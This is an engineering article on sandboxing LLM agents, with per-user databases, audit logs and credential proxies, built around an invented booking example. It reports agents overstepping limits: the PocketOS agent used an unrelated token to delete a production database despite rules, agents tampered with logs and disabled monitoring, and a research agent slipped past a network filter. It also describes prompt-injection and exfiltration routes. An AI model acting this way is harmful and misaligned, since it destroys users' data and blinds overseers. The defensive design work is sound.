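# Running LLM agents in a sandbox with a database for each user and an audit log of every state change

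## The parts of the system and one example run

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To have a model manage bookings, invoices or appointments, engineers wrap it in software that turns part of its output into actions, such as looking up a record, running a short program, changing a database entry or sending an email. An agent is a language model that such software calls repeatedly and that uses tools to carry out a task. Some agents have seriously damaged data they could access. The founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said a coding agent destroyed its production database in nine seconds (Financial Express, *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*). The company later recovered the data.

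One way to limit the damage an agent can do in these services is to isolate the parts of the system. Code that the agent writes runs in an isolated environment. Each user's data sits in a separate database, which stores a record of every change together with the change itself. Passwords and keys stay where the agent cannot read them. Similar products already exist. For example, the Mac program in Osaurus' *Agent DB & Self-Scheduling* gives each agent a private database and a changelog.

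### The parts

The harness is the ordinary program around the model. It builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and keeps its records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between model calls, and notes that this code is where a system gains or loses its evidence about a run.

A tool call is a structured request by the model that the harness run a named function with given arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits the request, and other code performs the operation and returns the result. On Anthropic's platform, according to *Handle tool calls*, each call carries an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, and the identifier is used later to match the result to the call. OpenHands, an open-source framework for agents that write software, validates each proposed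 call before anything executes, as its developers, Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describe in *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK*. Because the request is separate from its execution, ordinary code can refuse, limit or record an action before it happens.

Some tool calls run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, network and other systems. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, the harness and sandbox connect through one function that takes a name and an input and returns a string.

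Each user's records are in a separate database that holds only that user's data. The database stores data in tables. In a table of bookings, each row is one booking, and the columns give the guest, the flat, the dates and the status. This database is the source of truth, which means that its version counts as correct when copies of the data disagree. Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern* uses the term "authoritative data source". An agent system has copies in many places. The model's prompt may contain a list of bookings that was right two minutes ago, and a file in the sandbox may contain another list.

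A state change is any insertion, update or deletion in the source of truth. Programmers group database operations into transactions so that the operations in each one take effect together or not at all. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) says a transaction either commits, in which case its effects survive later failures, or aborts and has no effect.

The system also keeps two append-only logs, which programs can add to but not rewrite. The session log records the messages, tool calls and results of one agent run. The audit log records the state changes and the decisions that allowed them.

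The last part of the system handles external effects, which are actions whose results lie outside the system's own stores, such as sending an email or making a payment. An external effect usually needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a service. A credential proxy, a process outside the sandbox, adds the real credential to the outgoing request, so the agent never handles it.

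### Ana's bookings, an invented example

Ana, a made-up user, rents out holiday flats and keeps her bookings in a service built from the parts above. Her numbers are also made up.

At 10:02 Ana asks the agent to cancel duplicate bookings. The harness appends her message to the session log, builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and her message, and sends it to the model. The model returns a tool call for the list of bookings. The harness runs the query against Ana's database, which it selects based on her login, and returns the rows to the model. The model then writes a short script to compare the bookings and requests that it be run. The harness passes the script and the rows to the sandbox, and the script outputs twelve booking numbers.

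The model now issues a tool call to cancel all twelve bookings. The harness checks that this agent is allowed to cancel bookings, then opens a transaction in Ana's database. The transaction changes the status of twelve rows from confirmed to cancelled, records the old and new values of each in the audit log, and commits. Further tool calls send twelve cancellation emails and refund €180 to the guest of booking 7, using keys that the credential proxy supplies for the mail service and the payment provider. The model writes a closing message, which the harness logs and shows to Ana.

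Nine of the twelve rows are duplicates. The other three, bookings 7, 15 and 22, are real. A guest who books the same flat for two different weeks looks a lot like a guest whose booking someone entered twice. No part of the system has malfunctioned, since the tool calls were well formed, the transaction committed and the emails arrived.

At 10:20 Ana, who has noticed nothing wrong, returns to the booking screen. She corrects the phone number in booking 15 and adds booking 41 for the dates that booking 22 had held. At 11:00 a guest complains.

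The eighteen minutes between the request and Ana's edits make the repair hard. Rollback means returning stored data to an earlier state. Rolling the whole database back to 10:01 would restore the three lost bookings, but it would also erase a correct phone number and a valid new booking. It would not undo the emails or the €180. Those need compensation, a new action that offsets an effect no one can reverse, such as a correction sent after a wrong email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and governance in agent systems, similarly distinguishes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect such as a payment, and it ranks rollback as the rarest capability in the field. AppWorld and τ-bench, two benchmarks in which agents act on simulated services, score whether an action was correct, but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong one.

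### Two logs for two questions

When the guest complains, Ana can check the session log to see what the agent did and the audit log to see what has happened to her data. The two logs overlap less than one might expect.

| Event | Session log | Audit log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02, Ana's request | Her message | Nothing |
| The script compares bookings | The code and its output | Nothing |
| Cancellation of 12 rows | One tool call and its result | 12 changes, each with old and new status, and the decision that allowed them |
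| 12 emails and the €180 refund | The tool calls and their results | Only such rows as the service itself stores about them |
| 10:20, phone number and booking 41 | Nothing | One update and one insertion |

Designers most easily overlook the last row. Ana made those changes by hand, outside any agent run, so a service with only a session log would have no record of them, and a repair based on that log would overwrite her work. A tool call in the session log also shows only that the model requested something. If the database had crashed before the commit, the log would still contain the call, but no booking would have changed.

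A good session log holds more than tool calls. *L3M* (2026) presents a runtime for agents that extend themselves. Its log includes the system prompt, messages, the token count of each model reply, tool calls and results, changes to permissions and budgets, and rewinds, and only one process may write to it. Shah and Kathrotia tested how much the extra material matters by building 240 multi-step runs, half of them with a planted fault, such as a user constraint that disappears when the harness summarises a long history or an old approval that takes effect a second time. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7% of the faulty runs. Their own format, which records what crosses every boundary between prompt, history, memory and environment, caught 98.3%, with no false alarms on the healthy runs. They chose the faults and designed the format with the same list of failures in mind, so the 98.3% is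 an upper bound. The 16.7% is more informative because many services log only tool calls.

Keeping such a record adds little delay. Wang and colleagues found that storing an event in OpenHands takes less than a millisecond, which is negligible compared with the time a model call takes.

### What the design guards against, and what it assumes

Ana's case is a model mistake, in which an authorised agent does the wrong thing using actions it is allowed to take. Database designers have dealt with similar human errors for decades. Gray estimated that data-entry and authorisation errors cause one transaction in a hundred or more to fail, even when the hardware and software work perfectly. Permission checks can't catch a mistake like Ana's agent made, because cancelling bookings is the agent's job, so the design has to make such mistakes visible and repairable.

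In a prompt injection, the agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Suppose a guest fills the "special requests" box of a booking with an order to refund every stay this month. The agent reads that box whenever it reads the booking, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as Ana's request. Shah and Kathrotia cite InjecAgent, an early benchmark on which an agent with a leading model of its day followed planted instructions in about a quarter of cases. Rates vary with the model and the attack, and it is sensible to plan for a rate above zero. The separation of parts restricts what a model following planted text can reach (one user's database, a short list of tools, no credentials) and leaves a record of what it did, but does not stop the model from following the text.

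Crashes are the third hazard, and Anthropic's experience shows why it helps to keep the parts separate. Anthropic first ran the session, harness and sandbox in a single container, a packaged environment that shares one machine with others. When a container failed, the session was lost, and from outside, a bug in the harness looked the same as a dropped network packet. If the session log is stored elsewhere, a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. Separation can also cause problems. Wang and colleagues found that in the first version of OpenHands, where the agent and sandbox ran as two processes, one could crash while the other kept running, and their records of the work then disagreed. In Ana's case, the transaction ensures that if the power fails after the sixth cancellation, either all twelve rows change or none do, but it doesn't protect the emails in the same way.

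The fourth hazard is one user's data reaching another. In a shared table, a query that doesn't filter by owner returns other landlords' guests, and a model that writes its own queries will eventually leave out the filter. Giving each user a separate database prevents this for any query that runs inside it. Users can also harm one another without seeing each other's data. In early versions of OpenHands, when one user visited a large number of pages, the visits and their oversized screenshots could exhaust a container and crash other users' agents.

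All this assumes that no attacker has taken over the harness and that the operator, the company that runs the service, is honest. Shah and Kathrotia also exclude a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the audit records. Their attacker controls what the agent reads, and through that what it writes to memory, but cannot alter the harness or the store that holds the audit records. These are large assumptions, because the harness selects the database, checks the tool calls and writes the session log, so whoever controls it can do damage and forge the evidence. A hash chain, in which each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, reveals some later edits, but it cannot detect records that were false when the harness wrote them.

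Even where both assumptions hold, Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks open. An attacker can flood the harness with events or steer the agent to an unlogged channel. If Ana's script could open its own network connection, it could send her guest list anywhere without a tool call for the harness to record.

### From account books to agents

Gray traced the idea behind the audit log to bookkeeping. Accountants correct an error by marking it and adding a compensating entry, rather than altering the original, so the books stay a complete history of the business. Early computer systems followed this rule, partly because it was good accounting practice and partly because, with punched cards or tape, reading the old master file and writing a new one was easier than rewriting the old one. Disks made it easy to overwrite only the part that had changed, and most systems did so, which lost the old value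 unless it was saved elsewhere.

In Gray's recovery scheme, every undoable action leaves a log record with the time, the type of operation, the object, the old value and the new value. *ARIES*, published by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues in 1992, describes a recovery method based on write-ahead logging. The system may not overwrite stored data until the log record that could undo the change is on storage that survives a crash. After a failure, the database repeats the logged history and then undoes the transactions that never committed. Because these logs exist for recovery, operators may discard old records once they have suitable copies of the database, and Gray's records have no field for who wanted a change or why.

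*Event Sourcing* (Fowler, 2005) describes applications that record every change as an event and keep the events for as long as the data itself, so that a program can rebuild any past state by replaying them. Fowler noted that either the log or the current state can be the official record. Several recent agent systems use the log as the official record. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) presents a runtime in which all working data is a projection, meaning that the program recomputes it from the log on demand. In *ESAA*, dos Santos Filho (2026) has agents emit only structured intentions, which a conventional program validates and appends to a log. His evidence is two software projects, of 49 and 86 events, that both ran to completion. They show that the arrangement works at small scale, but they don't compare it with another design.

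For a service like Ana's, there are good reasons to make the database the official record instead of the event log. Replaying events would send her twelve emails again unless, as Fowler advises, a gateway blocks outside messages during the replay. Nakajima's runtime stores every model and tool response so that a replay doesn't repeat the calls. But program code may not read the clock or draw random numbers directly, and the runtime detects violations only when a later replay diverges. A bookings table needs none of these precautions, and the screen where Ana corrects a phone number can write to it in the usual way.

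The drawback of keeping a log beside the database is that the two can stop matching. Nakajima objects that most agent frameworks treat the log as a byproduct of the real computation. He is right to worry when a service writes to the database and the log separately, because a crash between the writes leaves either an unrecorded change or a record of a change that never happened. Committing both writes in one transaction prevents this without making the log the authoritative record. Fowler himself allows that more regular logging can supply an audit trail without event sourcing.

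## Running the agent's code apart from the program that controls it

The script that compared Ana's bookings was harmless, but nobody checked it before it ran. The model wrote it after reading the bookings, which can contain any text a guest types. A service that runs such code has to decide where to run it relative to the harness.

Engineers use three layouts for the harness and the generated code. In the first, both share a single container with the data, much as they share a laptop when someone runs a coding agent there. In the second, which *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes* (Chase, 2026) calls "sandbox as tool", the harness runs on the operator's ordinary servers and sends code over the network to a sandbox. In the third, the harness and the generated code each run in their own closed environment.

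| Layout | What a crash destroys | What injected instructions can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Single container | The run, its session log and any data on the container's disk | Ana's data, the harness's keys, both logs and the harness itself |
| Sandbox as a tool | If the sandbox dies, its files and the running script. If the harness dies, the step in progress, provided the session log is elsewhere | Through code, the files in the sandbox and any host the network rules allow. Through tool calls, whatever the tools permit |
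| Two isolated environments | The same as for a sandbox used as a tool | The same, but code that breaks into the harness is still shut off from the operator's other systems |

Builders like the single container because it is simple. Ready-made harnesses are written to use local files, and in a single container the files are local, as Luzzardi points out in *Multi-Player Agents Don't Fit in the Sandbox*. But Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* (2026) lists ways that generated code breaks things: builds that use up the memory, runaway scripts and corrupted filesystems. Each of these can also kill the retry logic that should recover from it, and a crashed container can't report its own failure. Rivet sells software for the separated layout, but OpenAI takes a similar view. *Sandbox Agents*, in its developer guide, describes a harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes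 and recommends keeping sensitive control work elsewhere.

Isolating the whole container protects the operator's other systems from the agent, but it does not protect the harness. Ubl and Arora (2026) observe in *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* that the generated code runs beside the harness and can steal its credentials. Chase quotes Nuno Campos of Witan Labs as saying that in this layout no part of an agent can have more privileges than its command line. If Ana's agent may fetch web pages to look up an address, every script it writes may do so too, and a hostile script could send out her guest list that way.

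Moving the harness out fixes this for code but not for tool calls. A model that follows the guest's planted refund order can request refunds from the harness without running a script, and in all three layouts the harness makes them unless a permission check or a person intervenes. Narrower tools help more here. Ubl and Arora advise giving a support agent a tool tied to one customer's data rather than one that takes a customer number, since planted text can change the number.

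The harness can be isolated too, in case hostile code gets into it from the sandbox. The harness reads whatever the sandbox returns, and an attacker can shape that output to exploit a bug in the harness. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system for running coding agents that treats everything from the sandbox as untrusted, limits each message to about a megabyte and checks file paths again outside the sandbox. If such checks fail, an attacker who takes over a harness on an ordinary server can reach whatever that server can reach. Running the harness in a separate virtual machine limits that access, but it doesn't protect Ana's bookings, because the harness needs access to her database wherever it runs.

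Ubl and Arora, writing for the hosting company Vercel, recommend running the harness and the agent's code in separate environments, and they expect this to become standard. Red Hat also argues that operators can't trust the agent runtime and need a sandbox layer around it. For a service like Ana's, running the sandbox as a tool is a sensible minimum. Isolating the harness too is worth the extra work if it would otherwise share servers with unrelated systems.

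### Anthropic's redesign of Managed Agents

Anthropic explained in April 2026 why its Managed Agents service had moved away from the single container. The old layout let the agent edit files directly, and engineers had no interfaces between services to design. But losing a container meant losing the session, so every container became what system administrators call a pet, a server that someone has to repair when it fails.

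Stuck sessions were also hard to investigate. Engineers could watch only a stream of events from the container, which didn't show where a failure had started. To find out, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container. The container often held a user's data, so Anthropic concluded that it essentially could not debug these sessions.

The harness was also built on the assumption that everything the model worked on was in the same container. Customers who wanted an agent to use resources in their own private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

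Anthropic's solution was to separate the session log, the harness and the sandbox, and to connect them through a few functions.

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| `emitEvent(id, event)` | Adds an event to the session log |
| `execute(name, input)` | Runs a named operation in a sandbox or other tool and returns text |
| `provision({resources})` | Sets up a new sandbox from a standard recipe |
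| `wake(sessionId)` | Starts a new harness for an existing session |
| `getSession(id)` | Retrieves that session's event log |

In Ana's run, the harness would use `emitEvent` to record her request and each later step, and `execute` to run the comparison script. If the sandbox failed partway through, the harness would catch the failure and pass it to the model as an ordinary tool error. If the model retried, `provision` would set up a new sandbox and the script would start over.

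If the harness failed instead, `wake` would start a new one, which would continue from the log that `getSession` returns and need nothing from the old harness's memory.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long run the harness summarises old messages or drops them from the prompt. Anthropic keeps the originals in the session log, and the harness can fetch any stretch of them with another function, `getEvents`. An engineer investigating a complaint like Ana's can therefore still read a message that the harness removed from the prompt an hour earlier.

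If the harness cancels the twelve bookings and crashes before it records the result, the session log holds a request with no result, just as it would if the harness had crashed before touching the database. A new harness that resumes from the last event and repeats the request could add a second set of changes and emails. AgentOS, a runtime documented in Rivet's *Sessions & Persistence*, never automatically resends a prompt when its delivery is uncertain. In Ana's service, the audit log shows whether the bookings were cancelled, because its entries commit together with the twelve cancellations or not at all. The new harness should check the audit log before it repeats anything.

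The redesign also made sessions start faster. In the old layout, every session waited for a container to start, even if it never ran any code. In the new one, the model can begin work while the sandbox starts, or without a sandbox. Anthropic reports that time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile.

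Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) attributes these figures to the company's own testing, but doesn't give the waits in seconds or describe the sessions. The figures also depend on the starting point, because a service that already creates sandboxes only when it needs them has no such wait to remove.

Anthropic now lets customers run the sandbox on their own machines while Anthropic runs the harness, which addresses the complaint about private networks. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, if none of the customer's machines is connected, a session waits in a queue rather than failing. OpenAI adopted the same split in April. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) describes restoring an agent in a fresh container from its last checkpoint.

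OpenAI's developer guide distinguishes three things an operator might want to recover after an interruption: the harness's position in the run, the connection to an existing sandbox, and the files from a sandbox that no longer exists. A snapshot restores the files but not the harness's position, and the session log can't restore files that existed only in the sandbox. Ana's comparison script doesn't need a snapshot because the harness can send the rows again, but an agent that has spent an hour preparing her annual accounts does need one.

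Separation slows each call to the sandbox because the call has to cross a network. Rivet estimates that this adds about 10 milliseconds within one data centre. That is short compared with a model call, but Chase warns that the delays add up when an agent makes many short calls.

Keeping the harness running takes more work, because an agent may run for hours and the operator may replace the server software during that time. Rivet warns that on ordinary web servers, two requests for the same agent can reach different machines, and both machines may run the agent and write to its history. Luzzardi's company saves a checkpoint after every turn so that a restarted server can continue from there. It also suspends the sandbox between commands. Luzzardi says a suspended sandbox resumes in 25 milliseconds, while starting a new one takes seconds.

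### Containers or small virtual machines

These two kinds of sandbox differ mainly in their kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. Containers on the same machine share its kernel. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security design for agents on the server-management system Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha (2026) considers ordinary containers too weak to isolate generated code because one kernel flaw can be enough to let the code escape.

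A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. Hostile code that takes over that kernel must still break through the program that runs the virtual machine, such as Amazon's Firecracker. *SideKernel* (2026) describes Firecracker's use in Amazon's Lambda service and by the sandbox providers E2B and Vercel. Another option, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the container and the real one, so the code has less of the real kernel to attack.

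Stronger isolation takes more time and computing power. Ghosh puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter sandbox, argues that containers and microVMs can be excessive for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. It also notes that gVisor can slow some build tools or cause compatibility problems.

Ana would barely notice a few hundred milliseconds on top of several model calls. A service that runs code for many customers on shared machines should therefore use microVMs, or gVisor where microVMs are unavailable. Each run should also get a new sandbox, because Podala Narasimha warns that reuse across users can carry contamination from one session into the next.

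The case for microVMs is based on their design, not on measured attack rates. Podala Narasimha reports no such rates, and *SideKernel* argues explicitly from architecture. Containers remain common even at large providers. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference*, for example, describes the company's sandboxes as isolated Linux containers.

### Closing the network by default

Under default-deny networking, code in the sandbox can contact only what the operator has allowed. Ana's comparison script needs no network, because the harness supplies the rows and reads back twelve booking numbers. Ghosh gives his microVMs no network card, so every connection must pass through a program outside the microVM that decides whether to allow it. Podala Narasimha also denies traffic in both directions by default, then allows specific services by name because their IP addresses can change.

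Operators need to check the default network setting. According to the sandbox reference, environments created through Anthropic's programming interface start with unrestricted networking, which gives the sandbox almost full access to the internet. Anthropic recommends the limited mode for most uses and warns that model behaviour is not a security control. In that mode, described in *Cloud environment setup*, the sandbox can reach no outside hosts until the customer lists some.

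Pluto Security, a security firm, tried several ways around the limited mode and found them all blocked. It cautioned that sandboxes may still reach some Anthropic infrastructure that isn't on the customer's list. According to Anthropic's *Security model*, customers who host the sandboxes themselves have to restrict outbound traffic.

An agent limited to a short list of allowed hosts can still leak data to them. Ghosh's system controls which hosts an agent contacts but doesn't check what the agent sends them. A list can also allow more access than the operator intended. In Anthropic's limited mode, the same list governs the sandbox and the tools for searching and reading the web, so generated code can also reach any site the customer adds for those tools.

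### Keeping approvals and the audit log out of reach

In 2026, agents under test or in training reached systems outside their sandboxes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents involving both containers and virtual machines, as well as audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Ghosh describes a case that OpenAI reported in September, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot despite a network filter. An operator therefore can't treat any sandbox as certain to hold, though these incidents don't show how often a given one will fail.

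The records that Ana needs after such a failure must therefore be stored where code in the sandbox can't write. The same applies to her approvals. If the service asked Ana to confirm twelve cancellations and saved her answer as a file in the sandbox, the agent's script could create that file itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, the customer's application on its platform approves or denies a waiting tool call by sending the session an event that contains the call's identifier. Ana's service should also store the twelve booking numbers with her answer, so that the agent can't later use her approval to cancel a different booking.

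Ana's audit log is in her database. The sandbox has no connection to that database, so the model can alter the log only through the harness's tools. If one of those tools can run any database command, planted text could lead the model to alter the log without writing any code. The harness must not give the model's commands permission to change the log's tables.

Teams that want to use a ready-made agent can leave its main loop in the sandbox and move the checks and records outside. In Ghosh's system, a separate signing program approves and records outgoing connections, changes to the user's files, and commands that start from outside the microVM. If that program stops responding, the system refuses every later action. This makes the record more complete but the service less available. For Ana, ten minutes without cancellations would be better than ten minutes of untraceable ones. The record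 still has gaps because the system doesn't log each process that a command starts inside the microVM.

In Abdollahi and colleagues' Airlock, the agent runs in one virtual machine, while another holds the access rules, credentials and audit log. Hardware protections isolate the machines from each other and from the host computer's operating system. Airlock also anchors log entries in an outside ledger, so later changes to them are detectable even if an attacker takes over the machine that wrote them.

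In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay for small messages worsened by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by at least half. The prototype needs modified firmware and a particular kind of Arm hardware, so few services could adopt it today.

### Testing the separation

An operator can test the layout with a copy of Ana's database and fake mail and payment services.

Adding a one-minute pause to the comparison script leaves time to destroy the sandbox mid-run. The session log should then show the tool call followed by an error, a new sandbox, and a second attempt that returns the same twelve numbers. No booking should have changed by that point. If the run waits forever, the harness is probably relying on the destroyed sandbox to report its own failure and needs a time limit. If Ana's original message has disappeared, part of the session log was stored in the sandbox.

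Tests should kill the harness in two separate runs. The first run should stop it just before the transaction that cancels the bookings and check that its replacement completes the work. The second should stop it after the transaction commits but before it writes the result to the session log. The audit log should then contain exactly twelve cancellations, and each guest should receive one email. Twenty-four entries mean that the new harness repeated the call without checking. Another test could start two replacement harnesses at once to check that only one can continue the session.

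To check that the log store is isolated, a script in the sandbox can try to connect to the store, Ana's database and the harness's internal address, and search the sandbox's files for either log. Every connection should fail, and the search should find nothing. The same connection checks should then run from the harness's environment, where those to the store and the database should succeed. Without this comparison, a connection that failed because of a mistyped address could be mistaken for evidence that the sandbox is secure.

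These checks can be quick enough to run after every software change. Ghosh's test suite starts a real microVM and runs 13 checks in 28.5 seconds, including one that confirms the microVM has no network interface.

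## Keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them

The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's production database used a credential that its owner had created for another purpose. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, have published accounts that differ on several points.

### The PocketOS deletion

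Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of disk storage. This required an API token, a string that authorizes a program's requests to Railway, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says he had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent deleted the production database with a single request using that token. Crane adds that PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands.

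Railway's own write-up, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token was long-lived, was on the customer's machine, and had account scope, the widest Railway offers. Railway's servers handled the request like one from a deployment script and deleted the volume immediately.

Crane claims that users can't restrict a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for one workspace or one project, and OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant another program specific permissions. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane still has a point about operations, because Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limiting where they work, not what they can do there.

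They also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway stored them in the deleted volume and that his newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. On 27 April Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its data from the most recent months. That matches Crane's first post, but Railway says PocketOS has all its data back.

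Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. A Railway employee explained this in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. A support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* says that administrators receive an email with a link that cancels the deletion. An agent that holds only the token can't intercept that email.

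The agent at PocketOS could read the token, and the token could delete a production database. Hiding the token would have solved only the first problem. If a proxy had added the same token to every request the agent sent to Railway, the deletion would still have succeeded.

Other companies have left keys where an agent could read them. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys. Another agent's credentials were all in a file that every process on its machine could read.

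### One request through a credential proxy

For Ana's €180 refund, the credential proxy has to supply the key to her payment provider account. The steps below broadly follow Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, which describes the company's own open-source proxy.

1. The refund tool builds a request to return €180 to the guest of booking 7. Where the key belongs, it writes a placeholder such as `__payment_key__`.
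2. A network setting sends the request to the proxy instead of the payment provider. The request is encrypted, so the proxy must decrypt it before changing it, and the tool must trust the proxy's certificate.
3. The proxy identifies the caller and checks the destination against its rules. In the design in Context's *Agents with zero credentials* (2026), the caller presents a key that works for one task only, and the proxy also checks whether that task may perform this action on this resource.
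4. The proxy reads the real key from an encrypted store and substitutes it for the placeholder.
5. The provider receives an ordinary authenticated request and makes the refund. Its response returns through the proxy.
6. The proxy logs Ana's session, the tool call's identifier, the destination, the amount, its decision and the provider's response code. It leaves out the key.

The log in step 6 includes requests that a script sends by itself, which never appear as tool calls in the session log. The demonstration in ZenML's tutorial *Credential proxy* prints the name of each header that the proxy adds but not its value. A header is a labelled line at the start of a web request, and many services expect the key in one called `Authorization`. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends also removing cookies and signed links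 from logs, because either can work as a credential.

Step 4 requires choosing where the proxy may insert the key. Infisical's proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, so it works with services that require the key in unusual places. But a hostile script could write the placeholder into a public comment, and such a proxy would publish the real key there. Restricting replacement to particular headers prevents this but breaks some services. Kenney and colleagues had a request fail, without exposing anything, because their system put the key in a header and the provider required it in the web address.

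A proxy should also overwrite any credential the script supplies. Otherwise a script could use an attacker's key to upload Ana's guest list to the attacker's account at a service her operator permits. According to Ubl and Arora, Vercel's proxy replaces any header with the same name as the one it inserts.

### Where the secret rests

Anthropic's old layout kept credentials in the same container as the generated code, so a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered narrower tokens but objected that they rely on an assumption about what a model can't do with limited access, and that this assumption weakens as models improve. Managed Agents instead uses two arrangements meant to prevent code in the sandbox from accessing the tokens.

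The first binds a credential to a resource. When a sandbox starts, the service uses a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox and set up the connection to the Git server. The agent can then pull and push code without handling the token.

The second keeps credentials in an encrypted vault behind a proxy. The proxy handles calls to tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. When the model calls a tool, the proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the service, so neither the model nor the harness ever has the credential.

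| Arrangement | Where the real credential rests | What the sandbox holds |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy that edits web requests | An encrypted store, and the proxy's memory during a request | A placeholder, and in some designs a key that only the proxy accepts |
| Git token bound at start-up | Depends on how the operator sets up the connection | A repository connected to its server |
| Vault behind a tool proxy | The vault, and the proxy's memory during a call | No credential for the service |

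Anthropic doesn't say where the Git token is stored after set-up. Anyone who copies the arrangement should check, because if the token is part of the repository's remote address, Git saves it in a configuration file inside the sandbox. Any script running there can open that file, even though the agent may never need to handle the token.

The vault suits Ana's service because refunds and emails are already separate tools with defined inputs. A proxy that edits web requests is more useful for coding agents, which run many ordinary programs built to contact services directly.

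Docker uses such a proxy for sandboxes on a developer's computer. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and the sandbox gets only a stand-in value such as `proxy-managed`. The real key is in the operating system's keychain, a password store that controls access by application. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker saves the key in a file instead, and any process that can read the file can get the key.

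Some of Docker's settings weaken this separation. One OAuth option sends the real token into the sandbox. Service keys are available to every sandbox by default, which in a service like Ana's would let one landlord's agent use another's key. Docker can also run a command on the host to fetch a key when one is needed. Docker warns users to store the program this command runs outside any folder the sandbox can write to. An agent that could edit the program could run its own code on the host.

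None of these arrangements helps if Ana pastes her payment key into the chat. The harness would put the key in the prompt and the append-only session log, and the model could repeat it in code or summaries. Kenney and colleagues recommend detecting keys in chat messages and blocking them, and offering a button for connecting the service properly. If a key gets through, Ana should cancel it at the payment provider, because deleting one message won't remove the other copies.

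Putting every key in one store also makes that store worth attacking. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on Railway in October 2026. The attacker partly escaped the isolation around a software build and read a credential from the build server. Railway intended that credential only for builds, but an internal scheduling system accepted it too. The attacker eventually obtained and decrypted the stored variables of up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Many customers keep passwords and keys in these settings. Cooper and colleagues believe the attacker wanted keys for AI providers.

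Vercel, which publishes proxy designs, also had a breach that was disclosed in April 2026. Trend Micro reports that attackers entered Vercel's internal systems through a compromised OAuth application belonging to Context.ai and exposed some customers' environment variables.

Infisical recommends running the proxy on a separate machine from the agent, because a container alone doesn't protect the keys against a kernel flaw. It also recommends making the proxy reachable only from the agent's private network, because anyone who can send it requests can use the credentials behind it. The proxy should also be close to the agent, because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row and small delays add up.

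### What a hidden credential still allows

A proxy mainly prevents credential theft. Kenney and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on a product made by their employer, Corvic. Code inside the sandbox searched for credentials in 20 environment variables, 12 likely file locations and the headers of its own outgoing requests. It also called three services that send back whatever they receive, and an unrelated service that should have received no credential. All 16 checks gave the expected result, and an authenticated request to GitHub succeeded, so the credential worked. Sixteen checks chosen by the vendor can't establish how often such a system fails, and they didn't cover redirects.

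The same researchers expect much less protection against misuse. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Adding the vault cut the score for finding a credential in the sandbox from 20 to 4, but the score for a credential with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, but the small second reduction is fairly convincing because the researchers have a reason to favour the product.

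The agent didn't need to steal a key for Ana's refund, because it asked for something it was allowed to do and the proxy added the key. *Incident Report*, an unverified account by murphycrews, describes a similar failure in which Railway's support agent misdiagnosed a missing storage bucket, replaced a user's working credentials with references to a new bucket and deployed the change without asking.

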